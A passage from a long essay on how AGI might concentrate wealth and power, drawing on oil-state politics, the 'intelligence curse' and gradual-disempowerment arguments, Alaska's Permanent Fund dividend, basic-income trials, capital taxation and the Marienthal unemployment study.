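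Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this only for the period before about 1980. As late as 1949, only four countries produced oil worth at least $100 per person in 2007 dollars, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments in the developing world took over their oil industries. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a $500 threshold, the rate was five times as high for countries below it.

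Haber and Menaldo also observed that most resource-dependent states became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil moved further toward democracy. Their explanation is convincing because it accounts for both results. A government that doesn't receive the oil money can't use it to cut taxes, reward supporters or pay soldiers.

Later evidence from countries whose oil was running out supports them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries in which production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in this period, but 15 years after the peak, these countries' democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 more than the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue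 fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive.

Masi and Ricciuti found that democracy declined after oil discoveries peaked. But production usually peaks years after discoveries do, so these governments could still expect plenty of oil income.

Oil seems to do less harm to people's health and education than to their political power. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) examined countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Average income and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened.

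Many studies find worse health and schooling in oil states, but most compare oil states with other countries that have the same average income. Suppose oil raises a country's income per person from $5,000 to $20,000, and child mortality falls from 60 to 30 per thousand. If other countries with an income of $20,000 have a rate of 10, this comparison will make oil look harmful, even though child mortality halved. Eibl and Hertog note that the few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve people's lives on average.

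### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AGI would put every government and large company in the position of an oil ruler. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their power by voting or revolting.
2. AGI will bring in the taxes and profits without people.
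3. AGI will also make it easier to resist people's threats.
4. Governments and companies will therefore stop investing in people, who will be unable to support themselves.

The first step applies to companies as well as governments. Technology companies offer their engineers free gourmet meals and laundry because engineers are expensive to replace. Governments build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property pay more tax.

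Drago and Laine also argue that jobs can disappear even when customers want a person to do them. Most parents may insist on a human teacher, but the school still needs money. If the government no longer gains from educating children and the parents have no wages, nobody will pay the teacher.

They expect AGI to be worse than oil for three reasons. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, offices and army, and AGI could replace all of them. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has reason to develop other industries and train workers for them, but AI would keep improving. Any government that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind governments that did not.

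The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He writes that industrial countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, much as Qaboos built schools. He argues that human-level AI would end the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, leaving elites no reason to support public education or a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe that deserves attention, whereas Drago and Laine consider it the default outcome.

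The evidence from oil states supports the argument about power better than the argument about welfare. Oil income helps autocrats stay in office, as the second and third steps suggest. But the fourth step implies that these rulers will neglect their people, and Smith's results are evidence against that. Rulers may care about their reputation, their relatives or their country, and a rich ruler can afford to be fairly generous.

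Drago and Laine know of Eibl and Hertog's study but give three reasons not to rely on the threat of revolt: rulers would still have no economic reason to invest in people, they could take back what they had given, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

Oman is evidence against the worry that rulers would take welfare back, because the left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s and the government still provides generous services. However, Eibl and Hertog think one reason such services last is that cutting them would give a new opposition a cause. That would not deter a ruler who had nothing to fear from an opposition, so whether welfare would last depends largely on how safe AI would make rulers.

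### When buying support still pays

A calculation shows how safe a selfish ruler must be before he stops paying for schools. Suppose he wants only to maximise the money he can expect to keep, and an uprising has a 30% chance of removing him and leaving him with nothing. Schools and clinics cost 20 and reduce the risk to 5%, because fewer people join the rebels. Surveillance and armed drones cost 5 and also reduce the risk to 5%. Doing both costs 25 and reduces it to 2%.

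If his income is 100 and he pays only for schools, he has a 95% chance of keeping 80, which is worth 76 on average.

| Ruler's income | Neither | Schools only | Drones only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 19 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 | 76 | 90.3 | 73.5 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 931 | 945 | 956 |

Before drones exist, the poor ruler builds nothing and the ruler with 100 builds schools, as Eibl and Hertog would expect. Once drones are available, the ruler with 100 buys them instead of schools, which is what Drago and Laine fear. But AI should also make governments much richer. The ruler with 1,000 buys drones and builds schools, because schools cost him only 2% of his income and a little extra safety is worth that much to him.

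Better drones could still lead him to stop paying for schools. In the example, schools cut the risk that remains with drones from 5% to 2%, a reduction of three-fifths. If schools always cut the remaining risk by three-fifths, he stops paying for them once drones alone reduce his risk below about 3.3%. With an income of 10,000, he would stop only once drones reduced it below about 0.33%. Better weapons therefore make it less necessary to keep people content even as growing wealth makes it cheaper, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

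Even if the ruler kept paying people, he would pay only as much as his safety required. He would have no particular reason to spend the money on education, since he wouldn't need their skills. Gulf governments already buy support in other ways, including public jobs. People in such a country might live well for generations, but they would have little say in how it was run and no way to protect their standard of living if the ruler changed his mind.

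### Gradual disempowerment

An oil ruler decides for himself what to do with the money, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that with AI, people could lose control of society without any ruler or machine planning it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also need people to function, which limits how far they can stray from what people want. They think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

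Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and most of them get their money from work. Companies therefore make what workers want to buy. If wages disappeared, companies would produce for whoever had money instead, including other automated companies.

Culture has also depended on people. When a belief ruined the community that held it, the belief tended to disappear with the community. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading after the people it harmed were gone.

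Governments need taxpayers, but they also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd has to find people willing to shoot, but an automated army might remove that need.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to lobby against laws that would protect workers. Measures that help people in one area may also weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI and gives the money to its citizens, for instance, they can buy things again, but the government gains power over them because it controls their income. It gains less power if citizens own shares instead, because confiscating shares is harder than stopping a cash payment.

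Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might become richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter, or they might become unable to afford food and housing because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as in Barnett's argument about the subsistence wage. They think this could eventually lead to human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

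Oil states provide a partial test of the claim about governments. A government that doesn't depend on taxpayers tends to stay authoritarian for longer, which supports the claim. The test is only partial because oil states still employ human soldiers and sell oil to human customers, so nobody has observed an economy or an army that could do without people. There is no comparable test of the claim about culture.

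The effect of oil is also partly reversible, as people gained some power when production declined and governments lost revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence to AI to be permanent, which is plausible if AI income never falls. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed many people, the loss of influence could stall too.

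Being needed also protects people less than the argument suggests. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly. Work gives people power when they can withhold it, which requires some freedom to strike, leave or organise. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states committed genocide and other atrocities even while relying on people. They argue only that this reliance limited how badly states could treat people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

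### Votes and the power to destroy

Democracies give people power whether or not anybody needs their work. A citizen who pays no tax has as many votes as one who pays millions. If elections remain free, voters can make the owners of machines support everyone else, and the intelligence curse fails at its third step. Drago and Laine largely accept this, calling democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse, so the disagreement is about whether democracy would last.

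Many scholars think democracy spread because industrialisation gave workers economic power and brought them together in large numbers, which made them easy to organise. If so, workers might lose their political power along with their economic power. Drago and Laine add an older military example. In the Bronze Age, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and both power and wealth became more equal. Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions can resist such pressures for a long time, but think incentives usually prevail.

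Even if democracy spread for this reason, it may survive after the reason is gone. Masi and Ricciuti cite a study by Kevin Tsui, who found that large oil discoveries slowed the transition to democracy in authoritarian countries but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic. An established democracy has courts, parties and newspapers that can resist a government that tries to cancel elections. But these institutions currently rely on soldiers and officials who might disobey such a government, so Tsui's result may not apply to a state that has automated both jobs.

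Trammell and Patel believe democratic control can outlast the need for workers. They argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Today high taxes may discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but this would no longer matter if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it.

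They also question whether power has to come from work. In their view, people can have real power because they are necessary for production or because they can cause enough destruction, and they could keep the power to destroy after losing their role in production. AI might spread that power more widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. As an extreme example, they describe a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year.

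Oman's rebels had this kind of power, since they got schools for their country by threatening the government, not by going on strike. But when separatists elsewhere threatened governments, the governments usually sent soldiers against them. Governments give in to such threats only if meeting the demand is easier than crushing the people who make it, and AI might make crushing them very easy. A virus would be harder to stop than a rebel army, but it would also endanger everyone the worker wanted to help. A society in which thousands of people could make such threats would probably not last long.

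Trammell and Patel want societies to find deliberate ways of sharing the power that used to come from work, though they don't recommend blackmail as one of them. They compare this to exercise: when machines took over physical labour, people became less fit, and the remedy was going to the gym rather than returning to farm work. They hope for a form of power large enough to give people a say in laws and spending but too small to cause a global collapse, but they don't specify what it would be.

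Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers suggests that a country could require people to staff its army and police even when machines would do the job better, so that an unlawful order would still need someone's consent. This would protect citizens without giving any of them the power to kill millions. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries that rely on people for defence to be at a serious disadvantage against countries that automate it. A government could safely rely on human soldiers only if its rivals did too, or if it could limit automation at home without weakening its defences against other countries.

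## Alaska's dividend and plans to share the income of machines

Alaska's government also relies largely on oil wealth, but it answers to voters, and every year since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal share of the proceeds. In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the royalties and similar income from oil and minerals goes into a Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's investment earnings but not the principal. The fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and grew to $91.9 billion by 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

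The original formula paid out about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend. Opponents sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, regardless of the formula. A 2018 law lets the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year but doesn't set how much of that goes to residents.

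| Year | Payment per person | Of which energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | – |
| 2016 | $1,022 | – |
| 2018 | $1,600 | – |
| 2020 | $992 | – |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the dividend in 2026, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a notice from the governor's office. At $1,000 each, the basic dividends cost about $600 million. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that $4.0 billion left the fund's earnings account to pay for the budget and the dividend, so only about 15% of that went directly to residents.

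If the fund were split equally among the recipients, each would own about $153,000 and could withdraw 5% a year, or more than $7,600. They get $1,000 because the state, which has no income tax or statewide sales tax, spends the rest on schools, roads and other services. Investment income now provides about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose.

The legislature must therefore weigh the dividend against public services in every budget. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature refused to make the spending cuts needed to pay for them. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend hurts poorer families most, because they have little other investment income. In 2024 the richest fifth of American households received about $10,200 on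 average from interest, dividends, rent and other property, and the middle fifth about $1,300. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four 8% of its income if it earns $50,000, but only 0.8% if it earns $500,000. However, cutting schools and clinics would also hurt poorer families, and an income tax would hurt them less than either cut.

### Do people stop working?

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) studied the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. Because nearly all Alaskans receive the dividend, they compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched its employment before the payments began. Afterwards, Alaska's employment rate stayed about the same as the mix's, but the proportion of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the mix.

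Some Alaskans probably chose to work less. But residents also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and Jones and Marinescu think this hiring offset the drop in work. The finding is reassuring about small payments, but $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too little to live on.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, helped found and fund, tested a much larger sum. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They recruited 3,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

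Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They received $11,400 a year more than that group, and their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop of about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

Recipients spent most of the free time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs. They spent about $310 more a month than the comparison group, mostly on food, rent and transport. Stress and food shortages declined at first, but the difference faded after the first year.

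Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. But there were too few recipients to affect local business, so the trial could not detect the extra hiring that seems to have happened in Alaska. Lost working hours also matter less as machines become able to do more. Today, if a warehouse worker stays at home, somebody has to leave the work undone or pay more for it. In a fully automated economy, a machine could do the work at little extra cost, and one of the main objections to a basic income would largely disappear.

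### When wages no longer spread the gains

The Alaskans and the people in the trial could add the payments to a wage. Without wages, a household's income would depend on what it owned or what others gave it. Trammell argues that ownership would then become ever more concentrated, because the process that has limited accumulation would stop.

Until now, extra machines have lowered their owners' returns and raised wages, because each machine needed a worker. Once machines can run without workers, the rich may be able to keep adding them without lowering their own returns or raising anyone's wages.

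How unequal incomes would become depends on who owns what now. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The average gap between two randomly chosen people is twice the Gini coefficient times the average amount. Trammell gives an American Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, so the average gap is 84% of the average income. For wealth, the Gini is 0.75 and the average gap is one and a half times the average wealth. The Gini for shares in listed companies is probably well over 0.9.

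| American households, by wealth | Portion of listed shares, 2023 | Holding relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest national Gini for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But different kinds of wealth would earn very different returns. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City isn't used to make robots or computers. The owners of companies would gain most, so income could become nearly as unequal as share ownership.

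Even a Gini of 0.95 would be stable only if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The rich tend to save a larger share, and they can invest in private companies closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today, founders of new companies sometimes overtake people with old fortunes, but if AI systems started the companies, the profits would go to the AI's owners.

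Inequality between countries would probably grow too. Poor countries have caught up partly by giving their underused workers modern machines, which raises output very quickly. This would no longer work if machines didn't need workers. Countries with oil or minerals could still sell them, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They admit that the tax would reduce saving, and so slow growth in an economy that grows by building more machines.

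Suppose the owners have capital of 1,000 that earns 10% a year, and they reinvest everything. After 30 years they have about 17,400, which earns 1,740 a year, and everyone else has nothing. Now suppose the government takes 40% of the income and distributes it to people who spend it all. Capital then grows by 6% a year to about 5,740. The tax leaves the economy only a third as large as it would have been, but the public is better off, because it receives an annual payment that has grown from 40 to 230 instead of nothing.

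Other taxes do less damage but also achieve less. A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but ownership could still become concentrated. Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, but taxes on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn. Trammell especially favours taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

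Capital can also move to a country with lower taxes. A factory usually can't move, but its owner can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the profit in the one with lower taxes. With a return of 5% a year, that country has twice as much of the capital as the other after just over eight years. With a return of 100%, which might be possible with full automation, this takes about seven months. Robot factories might also operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax laws.

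Governments can punish tax havens now because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories might soon be richer and better armed than the countries trying to punish it.

One way around this is to tax AI where people use it. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each sale of an AI model's output, which a company couldn't avoid by moving its data centre abroad. Companies that run their own models would be harder to tax. A firm that uses its own AI to design and make cars or medicines sells those products rather than AI output, so tax inspectors would have to measure its internal use of AI.

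The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks a capital tax would mostly hurt workers, even if every country imposed it. Suppose savers will spend their money unless they can earn 5% on it after tax. If governments take half of all investment income, machines have to earn 10% before tax. People then build fewer machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall, while savers still get their 5%. Workers pay a larger share of the tax when capital can grow or move more easily.

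Albrecht also doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever, unless machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task. But rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, new machines have to earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist. If their return fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when it received 70% or 80% of income.

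This second criticism does little to reduce the importance of ownership, because if capital received 80% of income, most people's position would still depend on how much capital they owned. The point about who pays the tax is stronger, but it applies only while machines still make workers more productive. In the long run of Restrepo's model, wages don't depend on the amount of compute, so a tax that only reduced that amount would not lower them. A heavy capital tax could therefore be harmful if governments introduced it too early, but necessary later.

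In the meantime, governments could tax unusually high profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will build something, from rents, which are anything they earn above it. If a data centre earns 40% a year and its owners would have built it for 10%, the government can tax the other 30% without discouraging construction. But it is hard to know the lowest return the owners would have accepted, especially when most such projects fail and investors count on large profits from the few that succeed.

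### Who would buy what the machines make?

Some writers expect owners to need ordinary people as customers, even if not as workers. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns of an economy with high productivity and low demand. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works out what would have to happen for output to shrink.

He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. If machines take over both jobs, the workers have no money, and the owners buy only 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but nobody would pay for the rest.

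In the formal version, output is whatever people want to buy:

Y = b / (1 − m)

Here b is the amount people spend regardless of income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so m falls when income moves from workers to owners. The formula divides by 1 − m because one person's spending becomes income for another, who spends part of it in turn. Lower prices raise b, but not by much if people already have nearly everything they want.

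| Labour share | Baseline spending b | Spent from each extra dollar, m | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, before AGI | 38 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 30% | 40 | 0.41 | 68 |
| 5%, Imas's example | 40 | 0.235 | 52 |
| 5%, with many new things to buy | 80 | 0.235 | 105 |

Output falls by almost half in Imas's example, but not if cheaper and newer goods double baseline spending. A collapse therefore requires the owners to have nearly everything they want. It also requires them not to invest the money they don't spend, because building a data centre creates demand too. To keep output from falling after such a drop in the labour share, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough to raise investment that much, the economy would shrink.

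Imas considers all this unlikely because people have always found new things to want, automation would probably be more gradual, and governments would react before output started to fall. Imas told Patel that Trammell had found the conditions so implausible that he called the essay "pretty dumb". Imas had replied to Trammell that the essay was meant to show how implausible they were. Patel added that investors would be unlikely to refuse to build data centres just when AGI had made them so useful.

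Saving too little could also shrink the economy, though more slowly. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings pay for new equipment. Programmers write software that lasts longer and longer, so companies eventually need fewer programmers. Wages fall, so the young save less and there is less money for equipment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its original level, while wages drop by 25%. But with a higher saving rate, later generations are better off.

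If the economy shrank, owners would have a selfish reason to share, since more customers would mean more sales. But if Imas and Trammell are right, owners could prosper by selling to one another and building more machines, and the economy could keep growing while most people had nothing. The case for sharing would then rest on justice or on everyone else's political power, and judging by the oil states, people could lose that power too.

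### Payments, shares or computers

Governments could share the income from machines through a basic income, which pays everyone the same amount of cash, or a negative income tax, which pays less to people who earn more. They could also give people shares in companies, an arrangement called universal basic capital, or buy data centres and share the computing power or the income from it.

Suppose a negative income tax gives a person with no earnings $12,000 a year and reduces that payment by 40 cents for every dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 gets $8,000 from the government and has $18,000 in total. At $30,000 the payment reaches zero, and anyone who earns more pays 40 cents in tax on each dollar above that. A basic income of $12,000 with a 40% tax on all earnings would leave everyone with the same amounts. The basic income looks more expensive because the government pays $12,000 even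 to the rich and then takes it back in tax. Paying it to the roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before counting that tax, about a tenth of the economy's output. As wages disappeared, even a negative income tax would pay nearly everyone the full amount.

| Scheme | How soon it could help | Main cost | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Within months of a new law | Full payment to everyone, every year | Stop or reduce the payment |
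| Negative income tax | Within months of a new law | Lower at first, but rises as wages fall | Stop or reduce the payment |
| Universal basic capital | After decades of saving, or sooner if the government transfers existing shares | Buying the shares | Confiscate the shares or tax them heavily |
| Public ownership of compute | Once the government has built or bought data centres | Buying the computers, then replacing them every few years | Keep the income, restrict access or sell the data centres |

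Universal basic capital takes a long time to build because each person needs a large stake for it to be useful. At a payout of 5% a year, an annual income of $12,000 requires $240,000 per person. If the government invested $2,000 a year for each person at a return of 5%, it would take 40 years to save that much. If AI raised returns to 15% and the fund could pay out 15% a year, $80,000 would be enough, and the government could save it in 14 years.

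Someone also has to choose the investments. Imas and Patel discussed what would happen if a government bought shares in today's leading AI companies and an unknown robotics company then took over the market. A broadly diversified fund reduces this risk, but it can't easily invest in companies that never sell shares to the public.

People who received a basic income could buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give three reasons why a government might still prefer to hand out shares directly. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect society from a few very powerful owners, a benefit individuals would not consider when investing. And large investors have access to better investments. Imas would forbid people from selling their shares, because anyone who sold them in an emergency or lost them to fraud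 might have no other way to make a living.

One disadvantage of public ownership of compute is that computers lose value quickly. A study that Trammell cites found that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, if a government bought data centres and never replaced anything, only 17% of their value would remain after five years. A company normally uses part of its revenue to replace old equipment, so its shareholders don't face this problem directly. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give each person a slice of a future AI model's capacity to use, sell or donate. The slice would keep its value only if somebody kept paying for new chips.

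The schemes also differ in how much people would depend on whoever governs. Imas told Patel that relying on a cheque for basic needs would be dangerous, because the next government could stop it. Alaska's experience supports his concern, since one governor vetoed half the dividend even though the fund was in good health. But the state has paid something every year since 1982, which suggests that voters can defend a payment that nearly all of them receive.

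Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control they give people over capital. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a public fund, the state is also a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens cast the shareholder votes and receive the dividends themselves. Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a device that can shut down a particular machine. People who no longer have jobs could use these devices together as a kind of strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of doing this badly. One angry person could presumably switch off something that others depended on.

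They think the fear that basic income would collapse may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work isn't considered valuable, especially the elderly. This is a fair point, but most taxpayers expect to grow old and need a pension themselves. Owners of robots would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income.

### What companies and governments propose

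Google DeepMind has published two assessments titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. In one, published in July, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compared eleven policies on welfare, people's control over their own lives, feasibility, and whether each policy would work in different futures. The other, a longer research paper, used a team of AI systems to assess 24 measures for scenarios ranging from small disruptions to an economy without work. It recommends introducing policies in stages, with a negative income tax at the centre.

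A negative income tax is a sensible start. It would pay little if AI displaced few people and more as wages fell, so no one would have to predict how many jobs AI would take or work out who lost a job because of it. But today, taxes on work would provide most of its money, and they would raise less as more people needed the payments, so it would eventually need another source of revenue. It also would not change who owns the machines.

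GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* discusses Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which he considered a future where the price of many kinds of labour falls towards zero. He proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, to be divided among all adult citizens along with the proceeds of a land tax. If citizens kept the shares, they would own about 22% of these companies after ten years, much faster than by waiting for a fund to grow from savings.

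OpenAI proposes a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism objects that this would make people's welfare depend on the booms and busts of the technology industry. A fund can soften the effect by holding many kinds of assets and by basing its payments on its average value over several years. Under Alaska's five-year average, a one-year fall of 40% in the fund's value would at first reduce the average by only 8%, though a long slump would eventually cut payments.

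Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes better unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%. It lists basic income, public funds and ways of sharing company ownership as options for unprecedented unemployment, but Anthropic is less certain about what would work in that case. Both companies would have to pay some of the taxes that fund such schemes, so their support has some value, but neither proposal commits them to a particular amount.

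Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the investor Vinod Khosla all support a basic income, according to Trammell and Ho. Musk prefers to speak of a "universal high income", which would be affordable if output grew enough. A tenth of American output could pay each adult about $12,000 a year today, or about $120,000 if output grew tenfold.

How soon AI could pay for a basic income by itself is uncertain. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output, without new taxes, once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation. That threshold would fall by half if the government took 33% of AI's profits instead of about 15%. These figures come from a simple model of the economy, so they are more useful for showing how much tax rates matter than for forecasting.

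Governments have done much less than companies and economists propose. The United States has started a very small version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market. If the money grows by 7% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. A 5% annual payout would then be $170, far less than Alaska's dividend.

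Nearly all these schemes would pay only the citizens of the country that runs them. People in countries with few AI companies and little capital would get nothing from an American fund, even if AI had eliminated their export industries. Windfall Trust therefore proposes a dividend for the whole world. The money would have to come mainly from the countries where the AI companies and their owners are, and most of the people who needed it could not vote there.

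## People who live without wages: the unemployed, the retired and the rich

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today. He expects AGI to take away people's feeling that others would miss them if they stopped. Even a generous dividend would replace only the money they get from work, not that feeling.

But few people's self-respect can depend on what would happen if half the workforce stopped working. If one supermarket cashier resigns today, output hardly changes and the shop soon replaces her. She may still feel needed, because her colleagues rely on her to turn up and her children rely on her pay. AGI would threaten her self-respect mainly by taking away these smaller ways of being needed, some of which don't require a job.

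Many people already live without a wage, or could if they wanted to, and researchers have studied them for almost a century. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of this research, cites an American poll in which 67% of people said that a person needs a job to have purpose and dignity. The experience of unemployed people seems to support this view, but most retired people seem to be counterexamples.

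### A village without work

Marienthal, a village about 20 miles south-east of Vienna, lived off a textile factory that closed in 1929. Three years later, only about 80 of its 1,500 inhabitants had work, according to Lazarsfeld's *An unemployed village* (1932). Lazarsfeld and his fellow psychologists didn't want to turn up as reporters, so they learned how people lived while handing out clothes, running a sewing class and offering medical help. They collected records on 478 families, 62 life histories, 80 people's accounts of how they spent their time, and 40 families' records of their meals, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020).

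In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel called the villagers' free time a "tragic gift". People borrowed half as many library books as before, stopped reading newspapers, even free ones, and left their political organisations. One man accounted for an hour of his morning by writing "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also timed people on the main street from behind a window. More than half of the men walked at only two miles an hour, compared with about a quarter of the women, and two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice.

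The women still had households to run, so Jahoda and colleagues described them as "merely unpaid". Yet many missed the factory too, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night. One 29-year-old said the day she could go back would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

The researchers judged that 23% of families were "unbroken", meaning that they still made plans and looked for work. Another 70% were resigned, looking after their homes and children but expecting nothing from the future. The remaining 7% had collapsed into despair or neglect. Mass unemployment made Marienthal's workers apathetic, although political activists of the time had expected it to make workers rebel. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people who lose the power to strike could revolt instead, as Oman's rebels did.

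Marienthal is only one village, however, and its people were poor as well as unemployed. Half of their suppers were coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld reported an average monthly income of 34 schillings for the unbroken and 23 for the broken, so hunger may explain much of the despair. About 60 people, most of them young, had already emigrated, and they were probably among the most energetic. The researchers' views may also have influenced the findings, since many of them were socialists who believed in meaningful work. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins.

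### The job or the pay?

In 1981 Jahoda listed five things that a job gives people besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. She thought unemployment makes people miserable mainly because they lose these things. The psychologist David Fryer replied that the main cause is lack of money, which stops people from planning and controlling their lives.

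A study of unemployed Australians supports both of them. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and activity did not. Chan and colleagues add that unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that those who drop out of clubs and outings do so largely because they can't afford them. But the Australian study surveyed people only once, and someone who is already depressed may take a gloomier view of their finances and status.

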